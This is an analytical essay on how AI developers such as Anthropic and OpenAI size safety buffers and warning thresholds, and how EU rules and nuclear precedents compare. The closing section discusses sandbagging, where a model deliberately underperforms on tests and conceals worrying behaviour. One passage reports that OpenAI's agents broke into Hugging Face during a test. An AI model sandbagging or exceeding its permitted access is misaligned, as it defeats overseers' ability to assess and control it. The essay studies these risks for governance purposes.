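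This is about as well as the practice can work. The safeguards were ready on the day of release, so R, the growth during the delay in the earlier formula, was close to 1. But Anthropic based its decision largely on a comparison with its previous model. A big jump in scores is a good reason for doubt, but a developer whose models improve in small steps might never see a big jump.

Anthropic also had to rule out the next level, ASL-4, and announced that Opus 4 did not need those protections. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Anthropic had never publicly defined ASL-4, though in 2023 it had promised to do so by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated.

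The objection is only partly right about the testing, because Anthropic had defined the higher capability threshold for weapons as substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme, which gave its staff something to test against. But it had not worked out the safeguards that threshold would require. If the staff had been unable to rule out that a model had reached the threshold, the policy would have required them to apply a standard that did not yet exist.

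### The AI research threshold

For AI research, Anthropic could use its checkpoint as a shortcut for ruling out the dangerous level, by then called AI R&D-4, at which a model could do a junior researcher's whole job. A model that failed the checkpoint's two-to-eight-hour software tasks could not be at that level.

By early 2026, models were becoming too capable to clear with the checkpoint alone. METR measures a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. A correction in March cut recent models' figures by up to 20%, which would still leave Opus 4.5 above four hours. Succeeding half the time doesn't show that a model can handle a wide range of tasks, but a model at that level can no longer be cleared without closer assessment. Once a model passes the checkpoint,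 staff have to judge directly whether it could hold down a job.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder. It did not want to rely on that judgement alone, so it also published a report on the model's sabotage risk. It had promised such a report, when it launched Opus 4.5, for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks of AI systems pursuing their own goals. By publishing the sabotage report, Anthropic met part of that requirement without conceding that the model had crossed the threshold.

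This was a sensible precaution, but it also shows how imprecise the rule is. Doubt was enough to trigger the safeguards for Opus 4. With Opus 4.6 the doubt was growing, but the company concluded that it could still rule the danger out. Outsiders cannot tell when ruling out the danger stops being "increasingly difficult" and the company becomes "unable" to do it.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed AI R&D-4, the threshold for a model that could replace a junior employee. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund noted that a single threshold had replaced the two older ones for AI research. To reach the new threshold, a model had to be able to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one, which was how Anthropic had previously interpreted the higher of the older two. On the company's old estimate that effective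 compute grew 35-fold a year, that means about 1,200-fold growth in a year (35 × 35).

Anthropic explained the rewrite at length in its announcement but did not mention removing this threshold. The timing proves little about motive, because a rewrite of that size must have been under way for some time. Still, the rewrite removed the threshold that Anthropic was struggling to rule out.

### Warning signs and test timing in version 3

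In the announcement, Anthropic explained why the old approach had disappointed it. The thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than the company expected, and it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now passed most of the tests that are quick and easy to run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high either. A large trial that it supported in a real laboratory also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are out by the time they finish.

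Version 3.0 changed the timing of the analysis and what happens in cases of doubt. The table compares it with the previous version and with version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular schedule | Full tests after six months' worth of post-training improvements | A Risk Report every three to six months | As in 3.0, describing the company up to 30 days before publication |
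| Growth that calls for a new analysis | Fourfold in effective compute | Public release of a "significantly more capable" model | As in 3.0, but with a different model for comparison |
| If the company cannot rule out danger | It acts as though the model has passed the threshold | It discusses whether it believes the model has passed | As in 3.0 |
| Early sign for AI research | Software tasks of two to eight hours | None, though adding one "may be sensible" | As in 3.0 |

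The third row matters most because version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has no equivalent of the old instruction to treat an unresolved case as a positive one. Anthropic still takes precautions in practice, and it promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons. It wrote that it could not yet say in detail beforehand which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

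Anthropic moved some of the caution into its definitions instead. A new category covers AI systems with access to sensitive assets if it is "plausible" that they could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Because this threshold requires only plausibility, it is designed to be reached early. At that point, Anthropic commits to describing the models' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk. Its stricter recommendation for the whole industry is to make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage.

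Anthropic has not replaced the fixed fourfold trigger with another number, and it has also changed which models it uses for comparison. Under version 3.0, it compared a new release with the models in its latest Risk Report. Under the later wording, it compares the release with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in the system card published with a release. If Anthropic released three models in a row, each 40% more capable than the last and each with a risk analysis in its system card, it might judge none of them significantly more capable than its predecessor, even though together they amount to a 2.7-fold gain. Anthropic should catch this in its next Risk Report, but that may be months away. Google DeepMind avoided the problem by comparing each update with the last version that it fully assessed.

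### Rewording the thresholds

In version 3.3, in force from 26 May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.0 covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, to make and use weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes like COVID-19. The new wording covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. The model must enable a well-resourced team to get from design to deployment when the team would otherwise have needed to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world.

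The change makes the threshold easier to reach in one respect, because Anthropic now counts weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, not only far worse ones. But a model that saves an expert team months of work on several steps and gets stuck on one could have met the old wording and would probably not meet the new one. Anthropic said it aimed to "better track the threat model of concern", and substituting for a specialist is easier to picture than significant help. Neither wording gives a number, so no one can calculate whether the threshold moved up or down overall.

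Anthropic changed its AI research threshold twice. In version 3.1, it specified that the threshold meant double the rate of progress in AI itself, because readers could have taken the original to mean doubling researchers' productivity. If effective compute would normally grow 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate would make it grow about 81-fold. Under the other change, a model also reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

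In version 3.4, Anthropic required progress to be double both the fastest sustained rate it had seen without much help from AI and the rate it would expect now without that help. Suppose progress used to be 9-fold a year, and a chip shortage would now cut it to 3-fold, but AI researchers bring it back to 9-fold. Because progress compounds, 9-fold a year is double the rate of 3-fold a year, so the model could meet the test in version 3.1. To meet the test in version 3.4, progress would have to reach 81-fold a year.

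Anthropic disclosed this change and explained it in the changelog. The threshold is meant to catch AI progress that feeds on itself, and a steady overall pace may simply continue. Still, the model in the example is just as good at research under either wording. If the chip shortage ended, progress could speed up quickly, and the threshold would be triggered only then.

### OpenAI's levels and its cyber designations

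OpenAI also began with a fixed interval. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), it promised to run tests at every doubling of effective compute during training. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi praised this commitment because Anthropic tested only at every fourfold increase. In the earlier example of a 120-day run that uses 12 times the effective compute of the last tested model, tests would be due on days 20, 40 and 80. If each round took a month, the second would be due before the first had finished. An interval that short therefore works only with quick tests, and Anthropic later found tests of that kind inconclusive in biology.

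OpenAI's first framework had four levels of risk: low, medium, high and critical. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), kept only High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, concedes that the lower levels had little practical effect, since everyone agreed that OpenAI could release a medium-risk model. But those levels had made it possible to track a model's rise along the scale. With only two levels, High has to serve as the warning for Critical.

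In cybersecurity, the High classification came about seven months before OpenAI confirmed that a model was Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) classified the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time the company had done so at a launch. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). It confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* and began a limited release two days later.

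The seven months are an upper estimate of the gap, because the February rating was precautionary and GPT-5.3-Codex may have been somewhat below High, while OpenAI suspected in August that Astra was already at Critical. OpenAI took 25 days from that suspicion to decide on the designation, and the model could have been at Critical the whole time. OpenAI's controls over its own use of the model had to cover that period.

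The LessWrong author had summarized the top of the old scale as "do not train further". In 2026, OpenAI instead relied on restricting access. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, and that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Whether that is enough depends on how well the restrictions hold, which the designation doesn't show. Axios had already reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the company planned to revise its rules after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July.

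Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold that could give a similar warning. Version 2.2 had listed cyber operations as a capability to watch, and Williams and Freund observed that version 3.0 dropped it without explanation. Anthropic had not restored it by version 3.4.

### Faster progress and an unchanged buffer

A buffer of fixed size lasts for less time when progress speeds up. If some measure of ability doubles every T months, then over t months it grows by a factor of

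2^(t/T)

For years, the usual estimate was that METR's time horizon doubled every seven months, which means it grew by a factor of 1.8 in six months. More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires success 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months, and at that rate the time horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 in six months. Before the March correction, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave 89 days for the period since 2024.

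The table applies these rates to a developer that sets its warning threshold at a third of the dangerous level and tests every six months.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Buffer left at the next test | How long the buffer lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | A factor of 1.7 | 11 months |
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | A factor of 1.06 | 6.3 months |
| 89 days | 4.1-fold | None | 4.6 months |

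Even if a developer leaves its framework unchanged, a threefold buffer gives less protection when capabilities grow faster. At the old rate, the buffer leaves reasonable room for weak tests and slow safeguards. With a doubling time of four months, it is nearly gone by the next test, and with a doubling time of 89 days, the model passes the dangerous level about six weeks before the test.

The same arithmetic applies to scheduled reports. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, a Risk Report may describe the company as it was 30 days before publication, and the next report may be six months away. Just before that next report appears, the latest published information can be seven months old, which at a four-month doubling time means 3.4-fold growth. Off-cycle analyses of individual models will often fill the gap, but only if Anthropic decides that a model is different enough to need one.

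Task length is only a proxy for danger. A model that can work for ten hours on a program may be no help with a virus. Anthropic found from talking to experts that work on viruses takes a lot of skill, often fails and tends to have bottleneck steps. Progress on a bottleneck can be slow for years and then sudden. Harm also depends on who can use the model and how good the defences are. Task length is also becoming hard to measure. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. Doubling times can't show how many doublings remain before a model is dangerous, so they are best used to check whether an interval is still plausible.

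### Is doubt a good enough alarm?

The best argument for adding safeguards while the danger is still uncertain is that proof comes too late. If Anthropic had waited for a firm answer about whether Opus 4 was dangerous, customers would have used the model without the stronger safeguards until the studies were finished. Unnecessary safeguards, by comparison, would use some extra computing power and block some harmless questions, and the company could remove them.

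This argument implies a rule of thumb that a developer should act when the probability of danger is above C/L, where C is the cost of safeguards and L is the cost of the harm they would prevent. If the harm would cost a hundred times as much as the safeguards, the developer should act at a probability of 1%, which gives a buffer of 2.6 or 5 in the first table. Under this rule, the developer does not need to measure the distance to D, and it acts sooner if its tests are worse.

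The same rule shrinks the buffer as safeguards get more expensive. If they cost 20 times as much and the harm stays the same, the developer will wait until the probability reaches 20%, and the fivefold buffer falls to 1.8. The harm should also be greater at higher levels, which ought to bring the required probability back down. But the developer pays for most of the safeguards while the public would suffer most of the harm, so a company that weighs only its own costs and losses will demand too much evidence of danger.

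Williams and Freund report that Anthropic recognized a version of this problem. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could have forced very costly safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. Version 3.0 weakened that incentive by reducing the consequences. Williams and Freund thought this more honest than keeping a promise the company would not follow, and they valued the new Risk Reports, but they pointed out that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. Version 3.2 partly addressed this by letting Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report.

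A warning is also less persuasive when the company giving it is unsure of the danger. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to act, but found that its own uncertainty weakened its case. Once a company has put precautionary safeguards on its leading models, being unable to rule out the first dangerous level is no longer news. The next warning has to come from a higher threshold, where the safeguards cost more and the company has a stronger incentive to conclude that it can still rule out the danger.

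The record so far is mixed on whether companies will act on possible danger when doing so is expensive. Opus 4 was an easy case because the safeguards were ready and fairly cheap. The AI research threshold was a harder case, and Anthropic replaced it while the company could still, with difficulty, rule out that its models had reached it. OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to pause some of its work on Astra is better evidence that companies will act under uncertainty, because it delayed a flagship model before OpenAI had established that the model was dangerous.

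## Safety margins asked for from outside the companies

Developers chose the size of every buffer described so far and could change it when they liked. Since July 2025, the European Union has asked them in writing for a safety margin, without specifying its size.

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the European Commission. Signing it is voluntary, but gives a company a recognized way to show that it meets its obligations under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. The code's safety and security chapter, which is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to developers of the most advanced models.

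### The margin in the EU Code

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, a developer must set measurable tiers for each serious risk, based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin" that must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for three kinds of uncertainty.

| What may be uncertain | Example in the Code | Nearest term in the earlier formula |
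|---|---|---|
| The sources of the risk | The model improves after the assessment | G and P |
| The assessment | Weak elicitation, or a poor record in similar assessments | E |
| The safeguards | People circumvent, deactivate or subvert them | None |

The last row covers a margin beyond companies' own buffers, which end at the dangerous capability level. Once a model passes that level, the developer depends on safeguards, which can also fail. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests until attackers find a trick that cuts this to 90%. Ten times as many dangerous requests now get through, although the model is no more capable. If the risk was acceptable only at 99%, the developer had no margin for this drop.

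The second row suggests that a developer could measure part of the margin by comparing its past estimates with what better-equipped testers later got out of the same models. It could then put the typical error into the formula from the last section. This would be better than a guess, though it would count only the errors that somebody later discovered.

The Code requires a developer to act when it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, and not to proceed until it has dealt with the problem. This is how the Code deals with delay, which it does not list as a separate uncertainty. The developer must also estimate in its framework when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its models have reached so far, and state its assumptions. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

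### Renewing assessments and recording changes

A developer must complete a full risk assessment before it releases a model, and another whenever it has good reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. If the developer deliberately changes a model enough to require a new assessment, it must finish that assessment before customers get the new version.

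Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies. The trigger points might depend on time, training compute or who has access to the model.

Anthropic also adopted a calendar interval of six months in 2024. The Code allows exceptions, for example when the model hasn't changed or when the company will release a more capable one in less than a month. The second exception is reasonable, but if the launch is delayed, the old report stays in place longer than intended.

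A company must review its framework at least every 12 months, counted from the release of a model. The review covers any failures to follow the framework and whether it will still be adequate for the year ahead. When the company updates the framework, it must add a changelog explaining how and why, with a version number and a date, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the update.

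The AI Office also receives a report on each model, which must include "details of the safety margins incorporated" and the foreseeable conditions under which the company's safety case would fail. Companies have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive information, so the public might never learn what margin a company used.

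California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The law requires thresholds but no margin below them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The fine gives companies some reason to avoid numerical commitments, because vague promises are harder to violate than precise ones.

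### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. In September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that it could also recall a model in an extreme case (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

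So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests, one about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, about copyright and training data.

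Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October, and links the figure of 30 companies to safety and security instead. A request does not mean that a company has broken the rules. Mondaq's list of subjects does not include safety margins, although a general question about safety could easily cover them.

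The European Commission has begun to explain other vague terms in the Code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in late October, interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It combines legal analysis with practices from other safety-critical industries to produce a detailed checklist. Similar guidance on Measure 4.1 could specify which calculations a margin must be based on without prescribing its size.

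### Limits on risk instead of capability

A developer can size a safety margin more easily once it has decided how much risk to accept. This is the main attraction of the risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues propose. For example, a threshold might limit how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

Other industries already have limits like this. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The hundredfold gap between those figures resembles a safety buffer, but it separates levels of risk rather than test scores.

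Koessler and colleagues propose that a company start from the risk it considers acceptable, work out how a model could contribute to the harm, and then decide which capabilities require which safeguards. For example, suppose a company accepts an added risk of 0.1% a year that somebody carries out a mass-casualty attack with its model's help. If there is a 1% chance each year that a capable group tries, the model may raise that group's chance of success by 10 percentage points. But if the chance of an attempt could be as high as 4%, the limit falls to 2.5 points. The company would need this fourfold margin because it is unsure how likely an attempt is, and testing the model would not reveal that need.

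The numbers in that example are invented, and the main problem with the method is that such numbers are easy to invent. Koessler and colleagues also accept that a fixed limit may tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. But they argue that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it took was acceptable, and avoids locking in particular safeguards too early. They want risk thresholds to inform the choice of capability thresholds but not determine it, and they consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the risk thresholds.

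*Towards AI-45° Law*, a December 2024 position paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University, places an early-warning Yellow Line on a graph of safety against capability. Ideally the two rise together along a 45-degree line. The paper's Red Lines lie well below that line, where a system is far more capable than it is safe, and cover dangers such as self-replication, deception and help with weapons.

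On this graph, a developer can move away from danger by improving its safeguards, even if its model is just as capable as before. That fits the EU Code, where a margin has to cover the safeguards as well as the model. But the paper gives no numbers for either line, and capability and safety have no common unit, so stretching one axis would change which systems fall on the 45-degree line. According to the paper, scientists first need to agree on what the risks are and where the boundaries should be, so the proposed Yellow Line does not have a specified position yet.

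### METR's template

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers who want to follow the EU Code, although METR warns that it may not fully comply and isn't necessarily METR's ideal. One of its tiers for cyberattacks begins when a model succeeds half the time at challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The template also suggests light tests each time effective compute doubles, and before staff give a model new tools or use it for significant internal work.

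The passage on margins is much closer to the Code's wording. It commits the developer to margins that are "appropriate for each systemic risk", lists the same uncertainties, and adds that past experience might show how far testers underestimate a model. A company could copy the passage into its framework without calculating anything. METR (2025) kept the phrase "appropriate safety margins" in its November revision.

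### How the companies' frameworks score

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, then at SaferAI, graded the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each framework, they scored every criterion and gave supporting quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

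The study covers warning indicators and safety margins under risk analysis and evaluation. It describes a good framework as one that first states the most risk the company will accept, then pairs a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard that safeguards must meet once that sign reaches a set threshold. The thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly.

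The median score for risk analysis was 17%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 39%, the lowest such figure among the study's four parts. The figure for governance was 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas risk analysis may need methods that people are still developing. These scores cover all of risk analysis, so a company with a low score might still have a decent safety margin. However, all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and without that definition it's hard to show that any margin is big enough.

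The grades cover what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do, and depend partly on the graders' judgement. They also predate Anthropic's version 3.0 and Google DeepMind's version 3.1. Still, it matters that even the highest grades are low, because under the EU Code companies are often expected to match at least the state of the art. If no company has a well-justified margin, a company can match its peers without having one.

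### Is "appropriate" a duty that anyone can check?

The AI Office can partly check a company's use of safety margins. It can check whether the company applied a margin, considered all three kinds of uncertainty, and sent in the details on time. It can also hold the company to the conditions under which the company said its safety case would fail. This last check is probably the most useful, because a statement like "this holds unless the model solves one of our simulated attacks" gives the regulator something definite to look for.

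The Code defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which does not settle how large a safety margin should be. One developer could set its warning threshold 10% below a dangerous level and another 80% below, and both could call their margins appropriate.

The Code doesn't require developers to "quantify the safety margin", although the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin reads it that way. It requires risk tiers to be measurable, but a developer may express its estimate of the risk as a word such as "moderate", which makes a numerical margin hard to calculate.

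The duty has some of the vagueness that defeated the old nuclear criterion, but the problem is less serious here because the Code ties the margin to a decision, lists what it has to cover, and makes the company explain itself to a regulator that can ask for more. Whether this is enough depends on how hard the AI Office presses companies, and the public will often be unable to tell.

The usual reply is that any fixed number would soon be wrong, and the AI Act's compute threshold is an example. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes alongside the chapter, the experts who led the drafting say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. The threshold may have suited the few models it covered at first, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass it within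 a few years. They want the Commission to update the threshold, and to review the Code about every two years.

A margin could go out of date just as quickly. The table shows where the warning threshold for the eight-hour cyber tier in METR's template would have to sit at the three rates of progress used in the last section. These thresholds are for a developer that reassesses its models every six months and whose tests understate the models' capabilities by a factor of 1.5. They include no allowance for later improvements or delay.

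| Time for ability to double | Growth in six months | Warning threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 2.9 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 1.9 hours |
| 89 days | 4.1-fold | 1.3 hours |

A regulator that had fixed the threshold at 2.9 hours when progress was slower would now get its warnings too late. But every row uses the same calculation with a different doubling time. The reply is therefore a good argument against writing a number into law, but only a weak one against requiring each developer to state its current number, explain the calculation and update the number when progress speeds up.

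A developer could still choose convenient inputs, such as assuming that its tests understate a model's capability by a factor of 1.1 rather than 1.5. At a four-month doubling time, that would raise the threshold from 1.9 to 2.6 hours. The number would look more precise than the evidence justified, as Anthropic's sixfold figure did. But the AI Office could ask why the company chose 1.1 and compare that figure with the company's record, whereas a promise of an "appropriate" margin contains no assumption that could turn out to be wrong.

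## How far the nuclear criteria carry over to AI frameworks

The EU's "appropriate" margin is vague in some of the same ways as the old nuclear "margin of safety". Nobody could consistently apply a rule against reducing an undefined margin, so in 1999 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission replaced that rule with a fixed limit and controls on the method. AI frameworks have rough counterparts to the parts of the nuclear system, but some match poorly.

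| Nuclear plant | AI developer | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | Dangerous capability level | **Weak.** The first is a number in a licence. The second is usually a description in words. |
| Trip setpoint | Warning threshold | Good. Both call for action before the limit, although a trip is automatic and a company has to decide to act. |
| Instrument error | Elicitation error | **Weak.** Engineers can calibrate an instrument against a better one, and its errors run both ways. Poor elicitation nearly always makes a model look less capable, and testers have no better instrument to check against. |
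| Method of evaluation | Tests, elicitation and scoring | Fair. Both can change the result while the plant or model stays the same, but engineers check reactor codes against experiments. |
| Licensing documents | Published framework | **Weak.** An operator needs permission to change its licence. A developer can rewrite its own framework. |

Each of the twelve policies METR compared in 2025 describes how the company will update it. Nuclear operators also update their safety reports, but they cannot use an update to remove the rule on when they must ask for permission.

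### Earlier comparisons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz sorts them into four groups, which cover the early atomic age, international security, international agreements and domestic safety regulation. The last group is the newest, and its lessons are about risk thresholds, oversight bodies, liability and incident reporting. Hatz does not mention the rule on plant changes.

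Critics of the analogy point out that AI is software, develops very fast, and is dominated by private companies, and that governments do not agree about its risks as they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that a comparison can be useful without a close match, because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself instructive. This argument justifies making the comparison, but anyone who wants to copy a particular nuclear rule still has to show that the two fields are alike in the ways the rule depends on.

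Other researchers have borrowed the safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan explain that British nuclear operators must submit a safety case and keep it up to date. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI models and cites nuclear licensing rules. The 1999 criteria are instead used to decide which changes need a fresh review.

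*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, also uses nuclear power to criticize AI frameworks. It notes that running a plant legally requires such deep understanding and so many backup protections that operators can often recover even from several unprecedented failures. None of the five AI developers' frameworks it examined provided for estimating any probabilities, including the chance of missing a dangerous capability. Collman, Rogero and Brewer would accept a guess at these probabilities if the company wrote it down and updated it.

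### What a framework would have to write down

To copy the first half of the 1999 solution, a developer would have to turn each dangerous capability level into a number on a named measure. When Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's policy, they found only one threshold with a fairly precise number, for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. Anthropic had not explained how it would measure that acceleration. Stelling and colleagues want thresholds to correspond to the tests that a company runs. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) adds that testers should agree on thresholds while designing a test instead of debating them after the results are in.

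The framework would also need to give the warning threshold as a number and list the allowances for growth, test error, later improvements and delay used to set it. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the threshold is still right after one of those allowances changes.

Any change to the dangerous level would need a full review, even if the change sounds stricter. The nuclear rule requires this for its limits, and AI developers have an extra reason to do the same, because it can be impossible to tell whether rewording a threshold has raised or lowered it. When Anthropic reworded its threshold for chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, the threshold became easier to reach in one respect and harder in another.

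For the second half, the developer would have to describe its method. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's list of what belongs to a method runs from mathematical models to the statistical treatment of results. An AI version would cover:

- the tasks, the number of attempts and the budget for each attempt
- the prompts, tools and extra training that testers give the model
- the rule for passing, including how testers count refusals and shortcuts
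- the statistics that turn the results into a score

The model itself is the input. So is any software that the company sells with it, since an attacker could use that too.

Small details on such a list can matter a lot. In March, METR (2026) corrected an error caused by a single penalty term that made the fitted curves too shallow. The correction cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

A developer cannot publish every detail of its tests, because public tasks may end up in training data and some tasks describe how to do harm. Nuclear operators had a milder version of this problem, since a safety report might name a computer code without describing it. Pietrangelo (1999), director of licensing at the industry's trade association, sent the regulator draft guidance under which naming the code was enough to make changes to it subject to control. Operators could screen changes and evaluate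 only those that went beyond the restrictions in the code's supporting documents. An AI developer could likewise name a test suite and its version in the framework, and keep the full description in an unpublished document that outside reviewers can read.

### Capability has no known failure point

No one can find a dangerous level of AI capability by testing to failure, the way engineers load steel until it breaks to learn roughly where a cooling system would fail. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a model that can meaningfully help an amateur build a bioweapon. To test for that, someone first has to decide how much help is meaningful and which weapons count. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) quotes Anthropic as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".

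But the draft guidance that Pietrangelo sent describes a nuclear limit as the point at which confidence in a barrier "begins to decrease", which isn't the failure point either. Choosing that point takes judgement, and regulators working from the same physics can disagree about how cautious to be. According to Behrens and Özcan, American operators must show that the yearly risk of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor, while the French threshold is ten times stricter.

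A developer could therefore choose the score above which its experts would no longer vouch for a model, and keep to that score. Later changes would then be visible, but the original choice could still be wrong. Engineers know that a reactor's limit is well short of failure, whereas an AI developer has no such assurance, and its limit could turn out to be above the score at which a model becomes dangerous.

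### Nobody has validated the tests

METR's time horizon is one of the best documented measures of AI ability, but it is still very uncertain. The test suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the lengths of the rest. A later METR analysis suggests that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of 4 of the true length. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. In a note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026), one of its main authors complained that many people overstate its precision.

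As a check, METR also altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This was strictly better than the model's real performance, yet its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to fit surprising failures on easy tasks. A nuclear regulator would be unlikely to approve a computer code with a similar flaw, such as predicting lower pressure when heat is added.

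The best reply is that controlling a method protects consistency as well as accuracy. For example, a reactor code's overestimates are part of a plant's margin. An inaccurate AI test can also support a buffer, as long as the developer sets its thresholds from that test's scores and keeps using that test.

This works only for errors that are similar from one model to the next. When METR moved the same tasks to different testing software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. The rise may be due to chance, but GPT-4o's average scores were significantly lower in the new software. A fixed method doesn't remove errors that differ between models, so the buffer still has to cover them.

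### A model may recognize the test

Collman and colleagues stress that in mature industries the system under assessment cannot subvert the assessment. The pressure in a pipe, for example, is the same whether or not anybody reads the gauge. A capable AI model may be able to subvert a test by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Tests then become least trustworthy just when a model has made a big leap in ability. Collman and colleagues add that researchers who found a worrying behaviour in a model have sometimes also found signs that the model was concealing it.

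This objection weakens the analogy more than the others do. A buffer can cover errors of a roughly known size, but a deliberate failure can hide any amount of ability. E in the earlier formula then has no upper bound, so no ratio between the dangerous level and the warning threshold is large enough to cover it.

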